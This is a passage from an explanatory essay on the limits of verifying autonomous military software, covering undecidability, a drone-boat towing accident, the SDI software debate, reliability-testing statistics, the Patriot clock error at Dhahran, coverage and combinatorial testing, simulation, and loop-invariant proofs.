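Lin and colleagues argue mainly from the limits of human memory. Nobody knows all of a program with millions of lines, but it does not quite follow that nobody can predict the effect of a command. If the designers ensure that only 200 lines can ever switch on the engine, somebody can work out when it will start by understanding those lines and whatever they depend on. Limited memory also cannot be the whole explanation, because the invented boat had only eight states, which anyone could have written out on the back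 of an envelope.

Size is an obstacle for computers as well as people. Scharre quotes the US Air Force's chief scientist's office, which concluded in 2015 that autonomous software has too many states and combinations of states for anyone to test each one. That is true of testing states one at a time, but a single argument can cover many states at once. The boat in the example had only one speed setting, but the finding holds at both 3 knots and 30 because the rules treat all speeds the same. A proof can use this kind of similarity on a large scale, and engineers can also build a proof in parts. But a person or a tool must first find some way in which the states are alike, and there may not be one if the code is badly organised.

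### What undecidability rules out

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) presents the short proof for readers concerned with weapons.

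Suppose somebody has written a procedure, Checker, that can always correctly determine whether a program will stop on a given input. One can then write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. Contrary loops forever if Checker returns yes and stops if Checker returns no. If Contrary is run on its own text, it therefore stops when Checker has returned that it would not, and loops when Checker has returned that it would stop. Checker is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

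Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly everything one might want to know about what programs do. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026), which includes a computer-checked proof, states that "no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable". A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which shows that anyone who could decide such a property could also solve the halting problem.

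The same construction works for the boat. Take any program P, and write boat software that first runs P and then, if P ever stops, switches on the engine while the boat is under tow. This software is dangerous exactly when P stops. A procedure that could decide whether any possible boat software is dangerous would also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

Both theorems concern all possible programs, so neither prevents anyone from proving that one particular program is safe, as the search of the repaired model did. A tool can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes returning "don't know". *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by the computer scientists Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes a tool that tries to prove that programs finish and can handle fragments of more than 20,000 lines. They tried it on device drivers, the programs that a computer uses to operate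 its attached hardware. In *Proving Program Termination* (2011), they complained about the popular belief that such proofs are always impossible.

Englert and colleagues apply their result too broadly. In their thought experiment, an engineer of doubtful loyalty delivers control software for a railway junction and its source code. A robot must release her if the software is sound and detain her if it will ever send a train towards people working on the track. They prove that no procedure always gets this right, even if she truthfully promises that the software always finishes quickly. They conclude that a defence ministry worried about sabotage could not have all the embedded software in its new weapons rechecked.

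But the ministry has an easier task than the robot, which has to release every honest engineer, including one whose code is so convoluted that nobody can tell what it does. The ministry can refuse to buy code it cannot check and ask for a version it can. No theorem rules this out, but it costs money because the ministry will sometimes reject software that would have worked perfectly.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should build AI models whose architecture guarantees a requirement on their outputs, instead of trying to verify it afterwards. Their reason is that no general method can check whether an arbitrary model meets such a requirement.

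The theorems also concern idealised computers with unlimited memory. A boat's computer has a fixed amount of memory and therefore a finite number of states, so in principle one could explore them all to find out whether it ever reaches a bad one. However, a single kilobyte of memory can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, which is far too many to explore one by one. For real machines, the main obstacle is usually the number of states, not undecidability, even when people cite undecidability as an argument against checking military software.

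### When the model leaves something out

The search covered all eight of the boat's states, but it checked only what was in the model, and the Navy's real towing accident in June 2025 happened differently. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes the account in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Support vessels were towing the Navy's drone boats out of a Californian harbour, with the drone boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent one drone boat a message that disabled the lock on its autonomy mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from all other objects, including the vessel it was tied to. The boat sped away, swerved from side to side in front of the towing vessel and overturned it.

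DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding that an inadvertent command turned the engine on. An anonymous source in Dawn's report also blamed poor communication between programs, so the operator's mistake may not fully explain the accident.

Keeping 80 metres from everything is a sensible rule in open water, but a boat being towed on a short line cannot follow it. The model of the invented boat could not have revealed this problem, because it included neither a distance rule nor an operator who sends the wrong message. Afterwards the boats received a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of the mode they were in. Both changes make a repeat less likely, but neither changes how the distance rule would make a towed boat behave.

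Sometimes the condition that triggers a failure is well known. According to Scharre, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line. Testing had not identified how crossing the line would affect the software.

Another example is the common rule that a driverless car should stop when its software is unsure. Stopping is a good way to avoid collisions, but a stationary car may satisfy every rule about collisions and still block a fire engine. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews publicly documented incidents between driverless cars and people, including first responders, and argues that the cars need to recognise who has authority on a road and cooperate with them, as well as avoid obstacles.

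Faster computers do not help with any of this, because a search covers only the situations that someone has included in it. Someone has to think of the tow line, the date line or the fire engine beforehand, or else discover the problem when the software is in use.

### Does "emergent" name anything more?

Even a very simple system can show emergent behaviour in the usual sense, meaning behaviour of the whole system that is stated in none of its rules and arises from how they interact. The invented boat's thrust under tow is an example, although the boat has only three rules and eight reachable states. Lin and colleagues add that growing complexity may lead to "emergent behaviors", which nobody programmed and which arise "out of sheer complexity". The boat is a counterexample to that last claim, but complexity does make such interactions more numerous and harder to find.

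Emergent behaviour can also be easy to predict. If every boat in a group keeps 100 metres behind the one ahead, the boats form a column, although no boat's software contains an instruction to form one. Swarm designers rely on effects like this. Scharre considers it a misunderstanding to call complex systems "unpredictable". They may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but nobody can verify their behaviour in all of them.

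"Emergent" is a useful description of where a behaviour comes from, but it does not explain why nobody foresaw it. If the other four obstacles were gone, engineers would have a complete model of a boat, its computers and its surroundings, and unlimited time to search it. They would find every behaviour, including the emergent ones. A behaviour could escape them only if it did not follow even from a full description of the boat's parts, their interactions and the world around them, and there is no good reason to think that software is like that. The same instructions with the same inputs and the same timing give the same result. For some programs there may be no quicker way to learn what they do than to run them, but this is the problem of size or undecidability again.

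The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which Scharre applies to autonomous weapons, holds that in some systems small failures combine in unexpected ways and spread too fast for anyone to respond. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Somebody had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators did not discover the stuck valve for two hours and twenty minutes.

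Perrow calls systems in which failures spread like this "tightly coupled". Coupling affects how much damage a surprise does, not whether anybody could have predicted it, and designers can often loosen it. If the invented boat sounded a horn and waited 30 seconds before restoring its speed, the other vessel's crew could cast off the line, even if no programmer had thought about towing.

Scharre also adopts Perrow's conclusion that accidents in tightly coupled, complex systems are inevitable over a long enough period. That is true of anything with a constant chance of failing, however small, so the conclusion is less informative than it sounds. At one chance in 1,000 a year, the probability of an accident takes nearly 700 years to reach one half. Perrow's theory does not give the accident rate, which a navy would want to know.

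Calling an accident normal can also excuse people who had been warned. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had misidentified the aircraft as a missile, the system for recognising friendly aircraft performed badly, and the human operator accepted the identification. Several failures combined, as the theory predicts. But according to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, many training exercises had already shown that the recognition system performed poorly, and nobody had fixed it.

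### The missile-defence dispute of 1985

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), needed software to track a Soviet missile attack and direct weapons against it. Adams, in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, describes an attack with thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, all within about 30 minutes. A 1983 government study estimated that the software would need 10 million lines of code, and some analysts later put the figure above 40 million.

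Parnas had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft and sat on the panel that advised SDI on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why he thought the software would never be trustworthy.

One of them concerns how people program. A teacher told Parnas that he taught students to "think like a computer", writing down what the machine must do first, then what it must do next, and so on. Parnas thought this worked only on problems "too small to matter". Once a program has branches and loops, there are many ways to reach the same point, and the programmer must remember all of them, along with what each piece of stored data means and when it is meaningful. The invented boat's stored speed, for example, stops being meaningful when somebody attaches a tow line.

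If outside events can arrive in any order, nobody can predict the order of the computer's actions. When several computers work at once, there is no single sequence to think through. Parnas recalled a space shuttle flight that, despite extensive testing, failed to start because the wrong combination of sequences had occurred.

His other objections were specific to SDI. Nobody could know the characteristics of Soviet warheads and decoys for certain before the battle, and the enemy could change some of them on the day. Without that knowledge, he argued, nobody could write a trustworthy specification, and a proof that the software met an untrustworthy one would mean little. He also argued that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions or repair it during so short a war. Programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to correct software, and Parnas believed that software only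 became reliable through such corrections.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, drafted a reply in July, *Computing for SDI* (1985). He wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs, though it might take great effort and a long time. Engineers could build simulated environments more demanding than the real one, prove parts of the program correct, and have computers check the proofs. He pointed to AT&T's telephone switching software, which was about as long as the SDI estimate and, he said, more complex in structure. It had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He also argued that a defence did not need to be perfect to deter an attack.

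In December he drafted another note, *Statement on SDI* (1985), in which he argued that the critics had correctly identified difficulties but then jumped to the conclusion that nobody could overcome them. He proposed a survey of how often software had caused failures, delays and extra costs in earlier large projects. His impression was that hardware had caused far more trouble, but he admitted that this came only from reading newspapers.

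McCarthy was right in principle, since the halting problem and Rice's theorem do not rule out verifying a particular program, however long. But Parnas had based his argument on what programmers could do in practice, not on those theorems. The absence of a theoretical barrier is a weak answer to an experienced engineer who explains why he could not do the work.

Parnas's view of the practical limits of proof, however, is now out of date. All the proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines, and the most practical methods applied only to programs that do one thing at a time. The tool that Cook and colleagues built works on fragments more than 40 times that length, although it proves only that they finish. Model checkers now routinely explore interleavings of concurrent steps, which Parnas thought only extensive testing could begin to sort out. They do this better than testing,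 because each test run exercises only one interleaving and may never hit the bad one.

Parnas also wrote that he could not build the SDI system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that. Nobody tested this, because nobody built the system Reagan had described. By 1990, as Adams explains, the first phase was meant only to make Soviet planners less confident that an attack would succeed. Parnas had taken "impotent and obsolete" literally, whereas McCarthy was content with deterrence, so they were judging the software against different specifications. A system that stops 60% of the missiles may meet McCarthy's specification very well even though it fails Parnas's completely.

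Parnas's argument about specifications and realistic tests has held up better. McCarthy partly conceded it, saying that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainties in the models of enemy weapons and that verification would also need the simulated environment. A proof would then depend on how closely that simulation resembled a Soviet attack, which nobody had seen. McCarthy's telephone example does not help much here, because AT&T knew a great deal about how people make calls and its customers were not trying to defeat the network.

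Adams gives an example closer to autonomous military software. The Pentagon's worldwide command and control system passed messages satisfactorily in routine operation, but its performance fell drastically when additional regional centres joined during an exercise.

A fleet of patrol boats is an easier problem than SDI because a navy can send the boats to sea many times, cut their radio links on purpose and correct the software between missions. It still has to decide what it wants them to do. After the US Navy sent an uncrewed vessel out with a carrier strike group in October 2026, Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised the question of what happens to such vessels if the ship controlling them is lost. The invented boat would stop, store its speed and wait for a link that never returns. A model checker could confirm that the boat will always do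 this, but not whether a navy would want it to during a battle.

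## How much confidence can testing buy?

Testing real software on a real boat exposes it to the tow line, the waves and the radio, even if nobody thought to include them in a model. But each run follows only one of an enormous number of possible sequences of events, so even a long trial is only a sample. How much confidence a trial without failures justifies depends mostly on its length and how closely it resembles real use.

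### How long a clean test has to be

Suppose a boat's software fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then e^(−λt), the continuous version of the (1 − *p*)ⁿ that applies to separate runs. If the true rate were λ or higher, a test of *t* hours would come out clean with a probability of at most e^(−λt). Someone who wants 99% confidence that the rate is below λ has to test for long enough to bring that probability down to 1%. Writing α for one minus the confidence,

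e^(−λt) = α, so t = −ln(α) / λ.

Claiming with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once per 10,000 hours requires about 46,000 hours of testing without a failure (10,000 × −ln(0.01), where −ln(0.01) is about 4.605). One boat would need over five years at sea to complete those hours, but a navy could complete them by running 50 boats for 921 hours each, or 38 days around the clock.

If fifty boats run continuously and each fails an average of once per 10,000 hours, the fleet will have about 44 failures a year. That may be tolerable if a failed boat stops in open water, but not if it opens fire.

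Software that meets the claim can also fail the test. A boat whose true failure rate is exactly one per 10,000 hours has only a 1% chance of running 46,000 hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its software would need to be about 44 times as reliable as claimed. About 66,000 hours with one failure would support the claim equally well, but only if nobody changes the software, because a repaired version starts with no test hours.

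Armed forces want frequent software updates. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that military software has to change within days or hours, while the platforms that carry it take decades to procure. If 50 boats receive an update every week, no version runs for more than 8,400 hours across the fleet, which supports a claim of about one failure per 1,800 hours at best. Engineers may argue that older evidence still counts because most of the code has not changed. This is often a reasonable judgement about the code, but the test does not establish it.

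For the airliner standard of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the formula gives 4.6 billion hours, which would take 50 aircraft over 10,000 years to fly. The standard is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years of service. They add that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against an enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs that protect against a system's own faults. Testing can therefore support the claims needed for some military systems, though those claims would be far too weak for an airliner.

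### Looking for a shortcut

Also in 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids the problem when lives depend on the software. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, ten copies tested at once would run for an average of 114,155 years before the first failure.

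Engineers can instead repair each fault as it appears, fit a curve to the improving results and try to predict from it how reliable the program will become. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. Extending the curve suggests that the program would meet the airliner standard after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

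Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by its 130th it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

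Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are difficult, and separate teams get the same ones wrong. Littlewood and Strigini accept that several versions are more reliable than one, but showing that they rarely fail together takes as much testing as before.

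Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a program handles one input a day in use, and engineers can test ten inputs a second, they could reach the airliner standard in about 16 months. This might help with rare tasks on an autonomous boat, such as a final check before it arms a weapon, but not with steering or flight control, which typically handle ten or more inputs every second.

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all. This is compatible with the older arguments. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that people often credited them with a fixed limit they had never proposed, such as one failure per 10,000 demands. The limit depends on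 the claim, the system and how much testing somebody will pay for.

### What earlier experience is worth

Most assessors know something about the software before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini account for this with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should give the software a 50% chance of running for another *t*₀ hours without one, so a thousand failure-free hours are a poor basis for expecting a million.

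In the simplest version of their model, earlier evidence works like extra hours on the test. If it is worth *b* clean hours, and the software then runs for *t*₀ more without failing, the probability that its failure rate is below λ is

1 − e^(−λ(b + t₀)).

Suppose an assessor gives the patrol boats credit for 30,000 hours because an almost identical boat has already run that long without failing. The 50 boats then need only about 16,000 more hours in total for 99% confidence, or 321 hours each. This result depends on the assessor's judgment of how many hours of credit the earlier experience deserves.

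A crash in 2026 shows how badly that can go wrong. On April 6, a YFQ-42A, one of the prototypes for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, crashed soon after taking off in the California desert. It was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that its standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A makes sharp, fighter-like turns and needed a new autopilot, which had flown only about 43 times.

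He cited the 9.3 million hours to contrast the two autopilots, not to claim credit for the new one. But if an assessor had credited the new autopilot with 1% of those hours, it would have had 93,000, twice what a claim of one failure per 10,000 hours requires. At 99% confidence, 43 flawless flights alone would have supported only a claim that fewer than about one flight in ten fails.

A development method's past success, like that of an earlier product, is only limited evidence that the next project will succeed. If a method has succeeded on all *n* of its projects and an assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds on the next one at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is about 92%.

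### The Patriot at Dhahran

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate during a run. Butler and Finelli acknowledge in a footnote that a changing rate would require even more testing, because engineers would have to test the software at each stage of a mission. The best-known military example of a changing rate is the Patriot missile system, whose clock error grew the longer it ran.

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery was protecting the nearby air base but did not fire at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports the findings of an investigation by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. It explains that after detecting a missile, the system predicted where the missile would be next and processed only the radar echoes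 from the range gate, a small region around that point. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection.

The computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second and multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the computer's 24-bit registers stored 0.1 as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), about one part in a million too small. Each tick therefore lost about 95 billionths of a second. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the loss comes to 0.34 seconds.

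GAO lists the effect on the range gate:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Either way, a Scud would be outside the range gate after the system had run for about 20 hours, so the system would stop tracking it, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

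Tracking depends on the difference between two times, so the errors from a slow clock nearly cancel if both times are slightly too small. Skeel found that they did not cancel in the Patriot because of a change programmers had made when adapting it to fast ballistic missiles. They had added a more accurate way of converting the time, which the program needed in about half a dozen places, but they inserted it in only some of them. The software then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the whole accumulated error went into the result, making it worse than if the programmers had left the old conversion everywhere.

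The Army could not have found this with short tests, however many it ran. Suppose it had tested the Patriot for 46,000 hours but restarted it every hour. The range gate would never have shifted by more than 7 metres, and the formula would have supported a claim of less than one failure per 10,000 hours. That claim would have been correct only for batteries restarted every hour. The ones in Saudi Arabia ran for longer, and a battery left on for four days would still have been unable to track a Scud.

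The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. Israeli forces attached data recorders to their batteries, and on February 11 they gave the Army's project office data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had declined to use recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Army assumed that other users ran their batteries for less time, but it corrected the software and released the new version on February 16.

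Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer every few hours would have prevented the problem and taken no more than 90 seconds each time. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. With an accurate clock, the battery could have tracked the missile but might still have failed to hit it. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The Army has since run an endurance test.

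### What code coverage measures

The Patriot's faulty multiplication must have run almost as soon as the system started. A tool that records which lines of code the tests have executed would have marked it as covered within seconds. Coverage is useful because a line that no test has executed could contain any error, but executing a line once shows only that it worked with the values used that time.

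Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement, and branch coverage requires them to make each decision come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which civil aviation rules require for the most critical airborne software, is stricter. For every condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the outcome. If the patrol boat's engine starts when the radio link is up and a speed is stored, or when somebody presses a manual start button, four tests are enough for MC/DC of that decision.

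| Test | Link up | Speed stored | Button pressed | Engine starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the link, tests 1 and 3 only in the stored speed, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. Trying every combination of these three conditions would take eight tests. With ten conditions, MC/DC may need as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

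All four tests pass, and the boat can still drive off with a tow line attached. The decision contains no condition about a tow line, so MC/DC does not require a test with one. Nor does it require a test in which the link fails, the line is attached and the link returns, in that order. Engineers could test each of the boat's three rules separately, reach full coverage of all of them and never run the sequence that causes the accident.

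### Testing combinations

Testing would be nearly hopeless if failures usually required many conditions to occur together, because the number of combinations grows so fast. The best evidence that they usually don't comes from research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined reports of real failures and counted how many factors had to combine to cause each one (*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, 2004).

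In recalled medical devices, a single factor triggered 66% of the failures, and one or two factors triggered 97%. The corresponding figures were 68% and 93% for a NASA database, and 42% and 70% for a web server. A web browser had the lowest share of single-factor failures, at 29%, but one or two factors accounted for 76%. No failure involved more than six factors.

This matters because testing all small combinations takes few tests. Twenty switches with two positions each have 1,048,576 possible settings, but eight tests can cover all four combinations of every pair of switches. In the first test, every switch is off. In the other seven, each switch is on exactly four times, and no two switches are on in the same four tests. Any two switches must be on together at least once, because four plus four is more than seven. Each must also be on in at least one test where the other is off, because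 their sets of four tests differ. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so the method works for up to 35 switches.

These eight tests would find any failure that depends on the positions of one or two switches, as long as somebody notices that the output is wrong. Covering combinations of more switches takes more tests, but still far fewer than a million. A navy that tests only the settings its engineers think of would benefit from adopting this method, which costs very little.

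The NIST figures come from failures that people noticed and explained. The same products may also have failures that need eight factors but happen so rarely that nobody has reported one. But an enemy who has captured a boat can take their time searching for a combination of factors that causes one, then produce it on purpose.

Switch settings also have no order, while the towing accident depends on the order of events. Testers can cover sequences in a similar way to settings. For example, running a list of events once forwards and once backwards puts every pair of events in both orders. But the invented boat fails in only one of the 24 possible orders of its four events, and a mission lasting weeks contains many thousands of events.

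The combinatorial objection does not apply to the Patriot's failure in the field, because that failure depended on only one factor, the time since the last restart. Combination testing would have found it if the testers had listed running time as a factor and included 100 hours among its values. But the Army had good reason to believe that nobody ran the system for that long, and combination testing covers only the factors and values that testers list.

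### What recent trials have found

Sea and flight trials are most useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to list. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported the episode, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes that report at length. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but a follow-up report by its personnel complained that company representatives had misguided the military.

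A dozen drifting boats endanger other vessels, yet a code reviewer would probably approve of the idling, because it is a sensible response to an input that the software cannot accept. The episode also shows why 50 boats that each run for 921 hours may not provide 46,000 independent hours of testing. Adding boats hardly helps if the trigger for a shared fault never occurs during the trial.

An anonymous source blamed the June capsizing and the July collision on a combination of software and people, but much is still unclear. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command that started the towed boat's engine. Two people told Reuters that after the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. The pause does not establish that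 L3Harris's software was at fault, and the company said it stood behind the product.

Video of the collision shows the moving boat approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Outsiders cannot tell whether the moving boat's software failed to detect the stalled boat, or detected it but did not turn the moving boat.

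All three episodes happened outside ordinary patrols, when one fleet was launching, one boat was under tow and another had broken down. People who specify a patrol boat naturally concentrate on patrolling and plan their reviews and simulations around it. A sea trial also includes launches, tows and breakdowns, whether or not anyone planned for them.

The YFQ-42A crash was similarly informative. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that the fault was in the autopilot, not in the "AI pilot" that decides on manoeuvres. General Atomics updated the software, and flights resumed on May 21. The Air Force said it had chosen to accept risk in testing to avoid it in operations. A prototype with nobody aboard can fairly be considered a small loss for finding a fault like this one, though the repaired autopilot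 then had to start building its own record.

More trials have followed. In July 2026 the Navy confirmed that one of its small reconnaissance drone boats had taken part in a live-fire exercise for the first time (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). Seven companies began testing larger vessels at sea that summer (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *Prototype Warfare*). In October another uncrewed jet, the YFQ-48A, made its first fully autonomous flight, weeks after the Air Force announced that it wanted 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). The same month, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that an F-22 had directed a third type of uncrewed jet in flight.

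These demonstrations show that the aircraft and boats can do what they did, but give almost no evidence of how often the vehicles will fail. One successful flight on its own rules out, at 99% confidence, only a failure probability above 99%. Estimating the failure rate requires knowing how many hours the systems ran and how many times they failed, and companies rarely publish both.

Anduril's Altius drone is a typical case. Two of them crashed during Air Force tests in November 2025. The company told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed. Even 2,000 hours without a failure would support only a claim of less than one failure per 430 hours. Anduril described test failures as a natural and intentional part of development. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes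 the company's example, a trial in which routine checks revealed a software fault that made a launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later. Testing and fixing the drone this way is good for removing faults, but the failure rate of the new version is still unknown.

### Simulation

Simulators can supply the test hours that sea trials cannot. If 10,000 computers each simulate a boat at 1,000 times real speed, they complete 4.6 billion simulated hours in 19 days. Butler and Finelli thought that real-time software would seldom run much faster in tests than in use, but Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They warned that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulated surroundings are accurate and whether the program that checks the results can detect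 a failure.

More simulated hours do not reduce these doubts. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulator omits something that would make the boat fail too often. A clean result then cannot justify more than 95% confidence, whether after a thousand hours or a billion.

Experiments with driverless cars give some idea of how much simulated and real results can differ. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car meeting a pedestrian and then repeated selected cases on a test track. More than 90% of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only about 60% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. The simulator was a good guide to which cases deserved a real test, but it was not nearly accurate enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 encounters.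 The researchers also tried only a small number of cases.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022) compared a small physical car with a detailed simulated copy. Some results carried over well enough to make the physical test unnecessary, but important differences remained even though the copy was faithful. Military developers have less to compare with, because although a navy can check simulated waves against real ones, it cannot check a simulated enemy until there is a war. Sofia and colleagues consider many civilian engineering methods suitable for defence, but want people to validate them in contested conditions first.

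A simulator can also hide a fault if its arithmetic is more precise than the real system's. If engineers had rewritten the Patriot's tracking calculation for a modern computer with 64-bit arithmetic, the clock error would have been far too small to matter, even after 100 simulated hours. To reproduce the failure, they would have had to run the original code with its 24-bit registers and start the clock late enough for the error to matter.

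## How does a formal proof cover every run, and what does it leave out?

A test runs a program on particular values, so even a billion hours of simulation cover only a sample of its possible runs. A proof uses letters that stand for any value, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² without anybody trying every pair of numbers. A short proof can therefore cover runs that have never happened. Methods of proving things about software differ in how much human ingenuity they need and how much they establish.

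### A proof about a loop

Suppose a patrol boat's software needs the distance to the nearest vessel, and the radar has supplied a list of *n* distances. A short program finds the smallest:

1. Set *m* to the first distance and *i* to 1.
2. As long as *i* is less than *n*, add 1 to *i*, and if the distance at position *i* is less than *m*, set *m* to that distance.
3. Return *m*.

The precondition, which must hold before the program starts, is that the list contains at least one distance. The postcondition, which must hold when the program finishes, is that *m* is the smallest distance in the list. Tests could confirm this for lists of three or 300 distances, but a list can have any length.

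The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every repetition of step 2. Here, the invariant is that *m* is the smallest of the first *i* distances. This is true at the start, when *i* is 1 and *m* is the first distance. If it is true before a repetition, it is still true afterwards, because the program compares *m* with the next distance and keeps the smaller. The repetitions must end, because *i* grows by 1 each time and *n* stays the same. When *i* reaches *n*, the invariant is the same as the postcondition.

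That argument covers lists of every length. A computer can check each step and often fill in the routine ones, but finding the invariant usually takes some thought. The proof does not cover an empty list, which violates the precondition. It also does not reveal the error when a radar routine records zero for a missing reading, because the program correctly returns that zero as the smallest number in the list.

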